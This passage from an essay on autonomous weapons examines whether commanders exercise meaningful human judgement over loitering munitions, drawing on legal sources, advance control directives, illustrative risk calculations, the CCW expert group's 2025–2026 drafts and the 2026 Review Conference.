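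That is a realistic account of how people influence a weapon, and it corrects the habit of looking only at the decision to fire. It is harder to say whether all these judgements amount to a judgement about any particular attack. In the F-16 case they do, because the analysts, the lawyer and the pilot all dealt with the same enemy position. The targeting cell had considered that position as a target before anyone approved the strike, so the pilot's ignorance did no harm.

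The munition's engineers judge that an object with a certain shape and heat is probably an armoured vehicle. The commander judges that armoured vehicles in this district probably belong to the enemy. Together, but not separately, these judgements support the conclusion that whatever the munition hits will probably be an enemy vehicle. But nobody has judged who will be standing beside it, and adding more engineers or staff officers would not change that. The judgements also have to be consistent with each other. If the engineers assumed that commanders would keep the munition away from civilian armoured vans, while the commander assumed that the software could recognise them, the munition could still target a van even though both assumptions were perhaps reasonable.

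In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Lena Trabucco describes an imaginary case of this kind. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area within 15 seconds. It sends its operator a request for approval, but strikes on its own with one second left, while the operator is still deliberating. The strike kills six noncombatants. Trabucco uses the case to turn attention from the operator to the developers and to the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas. All of them made decisions that shaped the outcome, but the drone struck before the operator had decided whether to attack this particular vehicle, which the planner had not considered.

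Trabucco writes that she is not suggesting all the stages "cumulatively constitute" meaningful human control. Just Security likewise accepts that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its environment may change. Its account also depends on operators to observe and terminate, but the munition has no operator after launch.

States have drawn on similar ideas. The United Kingdom holds that control comes from the combined effect of safeguards throughout a weapon's life. The Netherlands places it with commanders at the planning stage, an approach known as the "wider loop", which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call overly permissive. They also think it a mistake to look for one formula that suits every weapon and use. They are probably right, because a planning decision can determine anything from everything to very little about a strike, depending on the weapon.

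### Trying the views on five cases

Armed forces have long used weapons that strike some time after a person acts. The cases below differ in the length of the delay and in how much the person specified before it began.

| Case | Time from the last human decision to the strike | What the person specified | What can go wrong without a malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | About a minute | A point on the ground | Someone walks into the area |
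| Homing torpedo | Minutes | A ship that the crew has located | The torpedo misses and finds another ship |
| Naval mine | Days to years | Any ship that sets off the sensor | A merchant ship passes |
| Loitering munition | Up to six hours | Any armoured vehicle in 100 square kilometres | The vehicle is a bank's, or stands beside a crowd |
| Ceasefire after authorisation | Long enough for an agreement | An authorised military target | The reason for striking it has gone |

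Everyone can agree that firing a shell and attacking its target are one decision, because the gunner chose the place only a minute before the shell landed. This satisfies Human Rights Watch's demand for control over individual attacks, although its premise that unpredictability makes control meaningless would, taken strictly, mean that the gunner lacks meaningful control too.

A torpedo raises no difficulty while it pursues the ship the crew chose. If it misses and homes in on another, the crew may be responsible, as Schmitt and Thurnher would say, but no one has judged whether to attack that ship. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines forbids the use of torpedoes that do not become harmless after they miss, and the United States lists torpedoes that sink after a miss among the feasible precautions. The Hague rule would be hard to explain if a decision to attack one ship automatically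 extended to the next one the weapon found.

Naval mines are the hardest case for the view that the law requires a human judgement for every engagement. Nobody decides on each ship that a mine sinks, yet international law restricts naval mines without banning them. The Case Matrix Network lists placing mines among the kinds of evidence that a perpetrator directed an attack, which fits the view that laying a mine can itself be the attack. The 1907 convention allows unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, which suggests some unease about mines that drift out of human control.

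Defenders of the loitering munition can therefore cite mines as evidence that it may be lawful, but not as evidence of human judgement. The officer who lays a mine judges that a stretch of water is worth closing and that the risk to other shipping is acceptable, but makes no judgement about the ship that arrives three weeks later. The law allows this, but a policy that requires human judgement over the use of force might not.

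The views differ most over the munition. For the United States and for Schmitt and Thurnher, the commander's assessment at launch can be enough if it properly covered the whole area and period. Human Rights Watch would reject it because nobody judges the individual strike. Roff and Moyes would probably require a new order between strikes that are far apart. Jensen would ask only whether the software can apply the rules. The life-cycle view identifies the people who contributed but sets no threshold for when their contributions are enough.

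The ceasefire case comes from the US paper of 2018. Suppose the commander launches the munition at ten in the morning, the two sides agree to a ceasefire at noon, and at two the munition, still out of contact, destroys a tank. The tank belongs to the class that the commander authorised, and the software has worked perfectly. The United States still says that such a strike could be an "unintended engagement". This is hard to reconcile with the view that deployment is the attack, because if launching the munition was a decision to attack every tank it found, it is odd to say that the commander did not intend to hit this one.

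Defenders can reply that people often intend an attack without intending all its consequences. A gunner whose shell lands 20 seconds after an unexpected truce did judge the shot, since the gunner had no reason to consider a truce in the next minute. A six-hour delay is different, because a commander who knows that negotiators will meet at noon has to consider whether strikes in the afternoon would still be justified. If the commander has not considered this, no one has judged those strikes. The United States holds that decisions must be judged on the information available at the time. This protects a commander from blame for strikes made after a ceasefire that nobody could have expected, but it does not mean that anyone judged whether those strikes would be justified.

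A delay between launch and attack does little by itself to undermine a commander's judgement about a target. It matters because the facts have more time to change, and because a weapon that searches for longer comes across more objects that fit its target description. A slow missile that takes six hours to reach an ammunition bunker in an empty desert poses hardly more of a problem than a shell, because the target is fixed and little can change around it. But a change in the facts, such as a ceasefire, can undermine a judgement about even the most specific target. A broad target description can undermine the judgement even without a delay. If a munition sent to attack "any armoured vehicle" hit a bank's armoured van 30 seconds after launch, the description covered more than the commander had in mind, even though nothing had changed since launch.

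Whether deploying a weapon and attacking with it are one decision or two depends on the deployment. If the commander launches the weapon at a known target and the relevant facts are unlikely to change, there is nothing further to decide. If the target description is broad or the facts are likely to change, whether to strike a particular object at a particular moment is still undecided after launch, even if the law counts the whole deployment as a single attack.

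### Advance control directives

Perhaps the commander could answer that question beforehand, with enough care and detail. In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt proposes a way to do so. It borrows from medicine, where since the 1970s patients have used advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. A patient who refuses tube feeding makes a decision now that governs what others do later, when the consequences may include death. An "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous weapon in the same way while no one can intervene.

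The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would run the weapon through many simulated scenarios, slowing down operations too fast for people to follow and speeding up those too slow to hold their attention. The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it may operate in, the missions and actions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. The weapon would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, act only as the directive allows, and keep records for later review. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a set of rules for smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

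Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent from medicine. A patient's signature means little if the doctors withheld important facts or only discussed the decision in a hurry. Similarly, a commander who signs a directive without the relevant facts about the deployment has not made an autonomous decision. By this standard, a bare order to launch against "armoured vehicles" would often be inadequate. A good directive would improve on it by adding exceptions that narrow the target description and by forcing someone to think about the clinic before the munition is launched.

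Devitt acknowledges, however, that medical experience is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped in some settings, including with dementia patients, but much evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and the possibilities are very hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. Devitt warns that those who want to deploy autonomous systems in confusing conflicts should take this seriously. But Devitt also argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions that people have planned for, and will not change its mind.

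The two kinds of directive also differ in who applies them. When a patient can no longer speak, a relative or doctor reads the directive and judges what it implies for a condition the patient may never have imagined. In the munition, only software applies the directive, so nobody is there to interpret it if the planners did not describe the situation. The people at risk from the munition have not consented either, whereas a patient mainly accepts risks to himself.

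Information also goes out of date during careful preparation. A team that spends a month on a directive can consider far more scenarios than a commander on the morning of the launch, but it knows less about conditions that morning. The commander would therefore have to check the directive against the latest reports and change it where they disagree. In the running example, the directive could include instructions to ignore vehicles close to buildings and to stop searching at noon because negotiators are due to meet. Each instruction brings more of the possible strikes within the commander's judgement, provided that the planners thought of the condition and the munition can detect it. The munition could meet the noon deadline using a clock, but it would have no sensor able to detect a ceasefire that came an hour early.

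## Foreseeing the conditions of use, and limiting them

An advance control directive can cover only what its writers thought of, so its value depends on how much anyone can foresee about the hours after launch. Premise 2 is that judgement requires knowing the circumstances of a strike, and premise 3 is that the commander cannot foresee them. Both premises are too blunt, because commanders know some things about the coming hours much better than others. They can also reduce what they need to foresee by restricting where the weapon searches, for how long and for what.

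### Reliability, predictability and circumstances

In June 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, asked independent experts in robotics and AI how people keep control of autonomous machines in civilian life. The ICRC's resulting report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguishes reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance.

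For the loitering munition, reliability concerns the share of engines that cut out in flight, and predictability concerns whether the software will mistake a fire engine, with its steel body and hot motor, for an armoured vehicle. Whether a fire engine will drive through the district at three in the afternoon is a question about the conditions of use, and no one could answer it by studying the munition.

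The ICRC allows for this by using "predictability" in a narrow and a broad sense. People can predict a system in the narrow sense if they know how it carries out its task. To predict it in the broad sense, they must know the outcome, which also depends on what the system encounters. A sailor who understands the trigger of a naval mine knows what makes it explode, but not which ship will come by. The ICRC considers every autonomous weapon, however simple, unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense, because the environment sets it off. Software that learns its rules from examples adds unpredictability in the narrow sense as well.

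Better engineering can reduce how much a commander needs to know about what is in the district, though it cannot supply that knowledge. If the munition dependably left fire engines alone, the commander would not need to know where they were, and the same would be true of any other kind of object the software handled correctly. This works for telling vehicles apart but much less well for proportionality, because the munition would have to detect the people near a tank and weigh their lives against the value of destroying it. That value depends on how the rest of the battle is going.

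### Degrees of ignorance

The commander knows the odds of some events. If 20 of the last 1,000 munitions of this type failed in flight, two per cent is a fair estimate of the chance that the next one will fail, and weather records may give the chance of fog in the same way. A commander who accepts a known two per cent chance of failure has judged that risk about as well as anyone judges any risk.

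For other events, the commander can list the possibilities but cannot reliably estimate their probabilities. Refugees may take the northern road, the enemy may set out decoys, or negotiators may agree to a ceasefire. There are too few comparable cases to work from, and the enemy's choices depend partly on what it expects the commander to do. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called this "uncertainty", as distinct from measurable "risk". A commander can still take uncertainty into account, for instance by considering the worst case, sending a drone to check the road, or cancelling the mission if one of the possibilities would be intolerable.

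There are also possibilities that nobody has listed. Perhaps farmers in the district have bolted steel plates to their tractors so that they can plough mined fields, and this isn't in any intelligence report. A commander who hasn't thought of it cannot weigh it or write an exception for it into a directive. Once somebody mentions the tractors, the commander can treat them like any other uncertainty, which is a reason to show a plan to many people, including some who know the area. The list will still never be complete, and at best a commander can judge how many surprises are likely in a given place. There would be few on the open sea compared with a town under bombardment, where there would be many.

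A commander's knowledge also decays over time from one of these conditions into another. If a reconnaissance drone has just flown along the northern road and found it empty, the commander can be fairly confident about the next ten minutes but can infer almost nothing about the fifth hour. So premise 3 is false of some facts about a deployment and plainly true of others, and it becomes true of more facts the longer the weapon flies.

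### How much foresight the law requires

Defenders of autonomous weapons object that no commander foresees everything. An artillery officer cannot rule out that a child will run into the street in the half minute before a shell lands, yet nobody disputes that the officer exercises judgement over the use of force.

The law partly supports this objection, because it judges proportionality by what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information available at the time. If premise 2 required complete knowledge, it would rule out nearly every weapon that acts at a distance. It is plausible only if it requires just enough knowledge to make a reasonable estimate.

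But commanders may not rely only on what they already know. The treaty rule on precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets, so a commander cannot plead ignorance if a short reconnaissance flight would have provided the missing information. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I also classes an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a method or means whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) combine the two ideas in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. In their view, a user must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an autonomous weapon in an attack and be able to limit those effects.

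"Reasonable certainty" seems stricter than a reasonable estimate, but it applies to effects, which a person can be certain of without knowing the target. A commander may be quite sure that a weapon will destroy only military equipment inside a compound, but not know which lorry it will hit first. Under this standard, the commander has to foresee only the range of possible strikes, not each one, provided that all of them would be acceptable.

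The comparison with artillery still makes the munition look better than it is. An artillery officer knows roughly where the shell will land and can have someone look at the place before firing. The munition selects where it strikes, so its commander would have to have the whole district checked. It also searches for anything that resembles its target, so it can steer towards someone who has wandered into the area, which a shell does not do. If there is one bank van in 100 square kilometres, a stray shell will almost certainly miss it, but the munition may well find it.

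The officer also cannot avoid being ignorant of the last half minute when using that weapon, whereas the munition's commander chose a six-hour flight. If ten minutes would have been enough, the commander caused most of the ignorance that, according to the objection, should be excused.

### Limiting what the weapon can meet

The best reply to the argument from lack of foresight is that a commander who cannot foresee the conditions of use can restrict them until they are foreseeable. The commander chooses the hours and the area of use, and so can shorten the hours and shrink the area.

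Boulanin and colleagues sort the restrictions into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment, and controls through human-machine interaction. The parameters include the type of target, the task, the time and area of operation, the size of the weapon's effects, and fail-safe mechanisms. Controlling the environment means using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates. Human-machine interaction means supervising the weapon and intervening, which is impossible when a munition is out of radio contact. Boulanin and colleagues call for combining all three, which they say can reduce the unpredictability of an autonomous weapon, or at least compensate for it.

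Limiting the type of target reduces the number of things that can trigger the weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The law also lets armed forces attack objects that have become military through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and then went back to carrying civilians. A weapon sent to attack the bus might arrive after the change. A tank does not revert to civilian use in the same way, so a commander who limits the weapon to tanks removes one way the facts can change after launch.

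The restriction removes only some of the dangers, since a tank's crew may be surrendering or the tank may still be next to the clinic. The ICRC also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ban would not cover the munition in the running example, because it looks for vehicles, even though there are people inside them.

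The 2018 US paper's two examples, the enemy headquarters and the radar signal, rely on different limits. The boundary around the headquarters limits the area, and the commander must study that small area carefully. The radar signature limits the type of target, and a commander can rely on it while knowing rather little about the area. A commander who used both limits would know what kind of object the weapon might strike and roughly who might be near it.

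Armed forces have long relied on such limits. The ICRC cites a SIPRI survey that counted 49 existing systems able to select and attack targets without human intervention. As the ICRC described them in 2019, these systems mostly protected ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, attacked only objects or vehicles, ran in autonomous mode for limited periods, and stayed in one place. This record shows that limits are practical, but it is weaker support for the munition, because operators supervised almost all of these systems in real time and few of them roamed over land in search of a target. The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could be lawful "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

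### A calculation with invented figures

Multiplying the area a munition searches by the time it spends searching gives a rough measure of how much it may encounter. Six hours over 100 square kilometres gives 600 square-kilometre-hours, while ten minutes over 4 square kilometres gives about 0.67. The second search covers an area 25 times smaller and is 36 times shorter, so the result is 900 times smaller.

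Suppose civilian vehicles that the software would mistake for enemy armour turn up at a rate of 0.02 per square-kilometre-hour. The commander should then expect 12 such encounters on the long flight and about 0.013 on the short one. If the vehicles turn up independently of one another, the chance of encountering at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of encounters. At least one encounter is therefore practically certain on the long flight, while the chance on the short flight is about one in 75.

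This does not settle the matter in favour of limits, because the munition carries only one warhead and cannot hit 12 vans. The outcome depends on whether the first vehicle it identifies as a target is a van or a tank. If enemy vehicles appear at a rate of 0.08 per square-kilometre-hour, four times as often as civilian vehicles that it mistakes for them, one match in five is civilian, however long the flight and however large the area. The short flight is safer mainly because the munition usually finds nothing to attack, and not launching it would be safer still.

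The result changes if the commander knows something about the smaller area. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has just seen a tank company there, so the commander can expect the munition to come across three real targets in its ten minutes.

| Plan | Exposure (km² × hours) | Misleading civilian vehicles expected | Enemy vehicles expected | Chance that the munition strikes something | Chance that a strike hits a civilian vehicle |
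|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours over 100 km² | 600 | 12 | 48 | Almost 100% | 20% |
| Ten minutes over 4 km², chosen without intelligence | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.053 | 6% | 20% |
| Ten minutes over 4 km², where a drone has just seen tanks | 0.67 | 0.013 | 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

Both short flights have the same exposure. If a commander without intelligence repeated the flight until a munition hit something, there would still be a one in five chance that it hit a civilian vehicle. With the reconnaissance report, the chance falls to about one in 200. Confining the weapon to a small area therefore limits the harm from any single launch, but does not make the commander better informed. Limits on area and time support judgement when they are based on something the commander already knows.

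The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The most important is that misleading vehicles are spread evenly, when in fact traffic gathers on roads and at markets. If the 4 square kilometres contain a busy crossroads where such vehicles turn up at a rate of 1 instead of 0.02, the short flight has nearly an even chance of meeting one. Civilian vehicles also travel together, as in a convoy of evacuees, which makes encounters rarer than the formula implies but worse when they happen.

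The calculation also assumes that the munition's sensor covers its whole area all the time, but a real sensor covers only part of it at any moment. If the sensor covered 5 square kilometres at once, the long flight would amount to 30 square-kilometre-hours, and the expected encounters would fall from 12 to 0.6. The short flight would then have 45 times less exposure than the long one, which is still a large advantage but far less than 900 times. The calculation leaves out bystanders, so a strike on a real tank beside the clinic counts as a success in every row of the table.

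Probably nobody has measured the rate of 0.02 either, but a commander can compare two flights without knowing it. If the two areas are alike, the shorter flight will meet 900 times fewer misleading vehicles whatever the rate is. The same is true of surprises that nobody has listed, such as the armoured tractors. Limits on area and time therefore have an advantage over exceptions in a directive, which help only with situations that somebody foresaw.

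The method also gives a better answer to the comparison with artillery. If a shell's fragments kill within 50 metres and it lands a minute after firing, its exposure is about 0.00013 square-kilometre-hours, about 5,000 times less than that of the ten-minute flight. The comparison is rough, because a shell harms whoever is nearby, while the munition harms people in or near something that looks like armour. Still, the gunner's ignorance is on a much smaller scale than that of the commander of the six-hour flight, so an excuse for the gunner hardly excuses the commander.

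### Where limits fail

Confining an autonomous weapon to a set area does not keep civilians out of it. Families flee along whichever road seems safest that day, and the fighting changes where they go, so the commander's own operation can make the previous day's traffic figures useless. Warnings and exclusion zones help if people hear of them and have somewhere to go, but civilians may still be in an area the commander has declared empty.

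The enemy also adapts. Inflatable tanks with heaters inside can imitate the shape and warmth of real ones. Attacking a decoy wastes a munition, and if the decoy is beside a block of flats, the attack can lead to civilian deaths with no military gain, even if the munition works correctly. Over time, if crews learn to hide their vehicles under the canvas covers of ordinary lorries, the other side will be tempted to widen the target description to include lorries, and the limit on target type will lose much of its value.

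Some military objects have the same signature as civilian ones. Warships often carry the same commercial navigation radars as merchant ships, so a weapon that homed in on those signals could not distinguish between them. The US paper's example of air-defence radars avoids this problem, but their crews can switch the radars off.

A limit also works only if the weapon stays within it. An enemy who jams the munition's radio may jam satellite navigation too, and a munition that has lost its position may drift across a geographic boundary without detecting it. A time limit is more reliable because an onboard clock needs no external signal.

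Commanders may also be tempted to abandon strict limits, because the limits take away part of the reason for having the weapon. Human Rights Watch has pointed out that armies defended cluster munitions as weapons for the desert and then used them in towns, and something similar could well happen here. Commanders want a munition that searches for hours largely because they do not know where the enemy is. If they must already know that a tank company is in a particular 4 square kilometres, a guided missile might be enough. The searching munition would still have some advantage, since tanks move between the sighting and the strike, and it could find them again without a radio link when communications are jammed. But that advantage is much smaller than being able to search a whole district for an afternoon.

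### The UN expert group's text

The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The 18 December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict).

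The word "and" means that a commander would need to both anticipate and limit the munition's effects. A small box drawn at random limits the effects, but the commander could anticipate little about them beyond their maximum size. The reference to what IHL requires weakens this requirement, because governments that regard a reasonable estimate as sufficient under existing law can read the prohibition as adding nothing to that law.

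The December text then listed measures that states "should" take. Those responsible for a weapon's use should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The weapon should operate within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects. It should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's intervention. Otherwise, the software could rewrite limits the commander had set. The weapon should permit timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition out of radio contact could still meet this measure.

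None of these measures sets a numerical limit. The original plan has a defined perimeter, enclosing 100 square kilometres, and a set duration of six hours, so it would meet them unless someone decided that the commander had not "adequately" anticipated the effects. The GGE on LAWS also referred to effects throughout, much as Boulanin and colleagues do, and did not require knowledge of each target. On that point the draft is closer to the US position than to the campaigners' demand for control over every attack.

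By July 2026, according to the ICRC's working paper, a new draft had become stricter by requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons function. It kept the prohibition but dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which the ICRC found in earlier versions. In a joint appeal that August, the United Nations Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons and unpredictable ones. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon may count as unpredictable because of its design or because of how someone uses it. On that definition, using a weapon in the wrong place could be unlawful even if its workings are fully understood.

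The paragraphs on the human role remained in dispute until the end. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, shows the chair presenting another revision and sending those paragraphs to an informal session that night. Switzerland and Austria called the revised text a minimum basis for going further, while South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, and the report's wording may differ from the drafts. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

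According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the final report describes the systems the group had in mind as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, the chair distinguished between a particular formation that people have picked out and a category of targets, much as the US directive does. A system that selects its own targets within a category falls under the report's description. The description therefore covers the munition set to attack "armoured vehicles", but it may not cover a weapon sent after one identified tank company.

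EJIL: Talk! notes that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final wording describes them only as "operating together". In a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire, depending on what is available. The network's commander may be unable to foresee which machines will make up the weapon, let alone what it will encounter.

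Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that show the text leaves much unsettled. Its delegate told the meeting that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law. In Türkiye's view, they also do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A state that reads the report this way could approve the six-hour flight.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

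At their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva, the states in the CCW then had to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty seemed broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, noted that 163 countries had voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted the draft a year earlier.

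The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so a few of its 128 parties can block the rest. The legal news service JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

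Instead, the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the result as diluted.

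For at least that long, a commander's duty to anticipate and limit what an autonomous weapon does will come from existing law and from national policies, such as Directive 3000.09 in the United States. The directive's clause on time and area, like the one in the expert group's December text, sets no maximum for either, so a commander who intends a six-hour search over 100 square kilometres can comply with it.

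## Relying on programmers, manufacturers and subordinates

Whatever limits a commander sets on the loitering munition, nearly everything they believe about what it will attack comes from other people, such as the engineers who built it, the officials who tested it and the instructors who teach its manual. Premise 4 is that these people's knowledge does not make up for what the commander cannot foresee.

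One objection is that commanders rely on manufacturers' figures for every weapon. Artillery officers and pilots look up in a manual how far a shell's fragments fly or how often a bomb's fuse fails. They do not measure these things themselves, yet nobody concludes that they have failed to exercise judgement.

The objection succeeds for figures of this kind because the officer makes the judgement, using a fact the manufacturer supplied. If the manual gives a fragment radius of 50 metres, the officer still has to find out who is within 50 metres of the target and decide whether hitting it is worth the danger to them.

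### When the figure is about target selection

Suppose the munition's maker states that the software recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles. That figure depends on someone's decision about what counts as an armoured vehicle, as well as on how the mechanism performs. The software learned from images that people had labelled, and those people had to choose a label for an armoured ambulance, a police carrier, a bank's van and a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. Each choice affects what the munition will attack.

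Engineers also choose how closely an object must match the target profile before the munition attacks it. A strict setting lets more enemy vehicles escape, while a loose one leads to more attacks on the wrong objects. In an invented example, the strict setting accepts as targets 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles that the sensor detects and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles that resemble them. The loose setting accepts 95 per cent of the enemy vehicles and 10 per cent of the civilian ones.

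| What the sensor detects | Civilian share of accepted targets, strict setting | Civilian share of accepted targets, loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 enemy vehicles and 10 similar civilian ones | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 enemy vehicles and 40 similar civilian ones | 5% | 30% |

Where most vehicles belong to the enemy, a commander might reasonably prefer the loose setting, which accepts as targets ten more enemy vehicles and about one more civilian vehicle. Where most are civilian, the loose setting adds two or three enemy vehicles and three or four civilian ones. Deciding how many civilian vehicles to risk for each enemy vehicle is a judgement about the use of force. An engineer who fixes the setting in the factory makes that judgement for every district where the munition is used.

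Engineers might tell a commander that the munition's loose setting will accept one in ten similar civilian vehicles as targets. If the commander then decides whether that is tolerable in the district where it will be used, the commander is relying on the engineers for a prediction about how the munition will behave. But a commander who launches it on its default setting is adopting the engineers' judgement about whom to attack, perhaps without realising that they made one.

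It is often proper to adopt someone else's judgement. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example relied on a targeting cell that had studied the enemy position, but the munition's engineers have not studied any of the vehicles in the district. They could return some of the judgement to the commander by making the setting adjustable and explaining what each choice does. The commander would then need an estimate of how many civilian vehicles are in the district, which no manufacturer can provide.

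### Why a maker's prediction may be wrong

Even a prediction about the mechanism alone can fail, partly because large programs can contain the untested interactions Human Rights Watch warns about. A program with 20 functions that can each be on or off has more than a million combinations, too many to test in flight. Suppose a munition switches to backup navigation when an enemy jams its satellite signal, and the backup takes computing power away from the camera software. Both parts may have passed their own tests, but the munition would recognise vehicles less well while an enemy was jamming it.

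A further problem with software that learns from data is that its makers cannot read its rules. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that people could understand in principle, but that are too large for anyone to check, from systems that nobody is in a position to understand at all. They think that virtually all software trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. Its developers may not know which parts of the resulting program come from their own instructions and which from patterns in the data. An engineer therefore cannot work out from the program what the munition will do when it detects a tractor with steel plates bolted to it. Someone has to test it on such a tractor, and they will only do so if they have thought of that case.

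Wood and Rebera illustrate the danger with security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the software only advises a guard, the guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon attacks the person. Users may also be unable to prevent this by restricting where they deploy the weapon, because they do not know that the software can make this mistake.

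A prediction also holds only for the conditions its author had in mind. A recognition rate of 95 per cent might apply to daylight, dry weather and vehicles in the open, and those conditions can easily be left out as the figure is copied from an engineer's report to a sales brochure to a briefing slide. A commander who then applies the figure to a snowbound town is making a prediction the engineers did not make.

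Sellers want the contract, and officials who have spent years on a programme want it to succeed. This affects which figures they report and how hard they look for failures more often than it makes the figures false. The same is true of shell makers, but an army that fires thousands of shells in training soon finds out if the stated range is wrong. It has far fewer chances to find out how an autonomous munition responds to an unusual vehicle in a foreign town.

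### What a commander would need to know

An average success rate gives a commander little to act on. It would be more useful to know that the munition confuses tracked excavators with tanks when it sees them from above in rain, because the commander could check the forecast and ask whether there is a building site in the district. A commander needs a list of known failures, specific enough to compare with a map. The commander also needs to know what light, weather, terrain and types of vehicle the munition is designed to handle, and what it does outside those limits. A munition that stops searching when fog comes in is much less dangerous than one that keeps searching with poor images.

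Updates make this information outdated. A new version trained on more images may recognise tanks better and excavators worse, so a commander's good experience with one version is weak evidence about the next. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, and that a new version can replace the old one before anyone has fully reviewed it. The commander needs to know which version is in the launcher and what has changed, including any failures the update introduced.

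Training can convey some of this. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled user to an animal handler, who learns from small cues what an animal is likely to do, and they think people can get to know an opaque system in a similar way. This may work for a system that its users watch every day. A loitering munition flies out of contact and destroys itself, so its users mostly have to learn from simulators and recordings of test flights. If the simulator's designers shared the engineers' assumptions about what a battlefield contains, practice on it will make users more confident without making them better informed. Training cannot close the gap completely. Wood and Rebera expect that virtually no user will be expert in both the technology and the military task.

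They conclude that, by default, commanders should not deploy an opaque system. A commander who lacks a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be ought not to use it. A commander who understands it only partly should first look for conventional software or human subordinates who could do the job, and should set tighter limits on where and when the system operates to allow for what they don't understand. This demanding standard supports premise 4 to the extent that a manufacturer's headline figure would not meet it.

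They allow an exception because they treat judgement as a limited resource. Their example is a commander who faces an enemy massing manned and unmanned units in the air and on the ground. She can cope for now, but if the enemy opened another front, she would face more decisions than she could make well, and neither colleagues nor conventional software could take over enough of them. She might then let an opaque system analyse surveillance data or launch interceptors when preset triggers are met. She might even give it the whole targeting process, but only against a limited set of targets such as incoming missiles and drones.

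This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it does not show that a commander who deploys the system has judged the attacks. She deploys it because she cannot make all those judgements herself. She judges her own limits, the system and the kind of target. For incoming missiles, that may be nearly all she needs to judge, since few civilians will be near them. For vehicles in an inhabited district, she would hand over the cases that most need a person's attention. Wood and Rebera themselves argue that people respond to features of a situation that no one can write down as rules. If so, no one can put those features into the software or an order beforehand.

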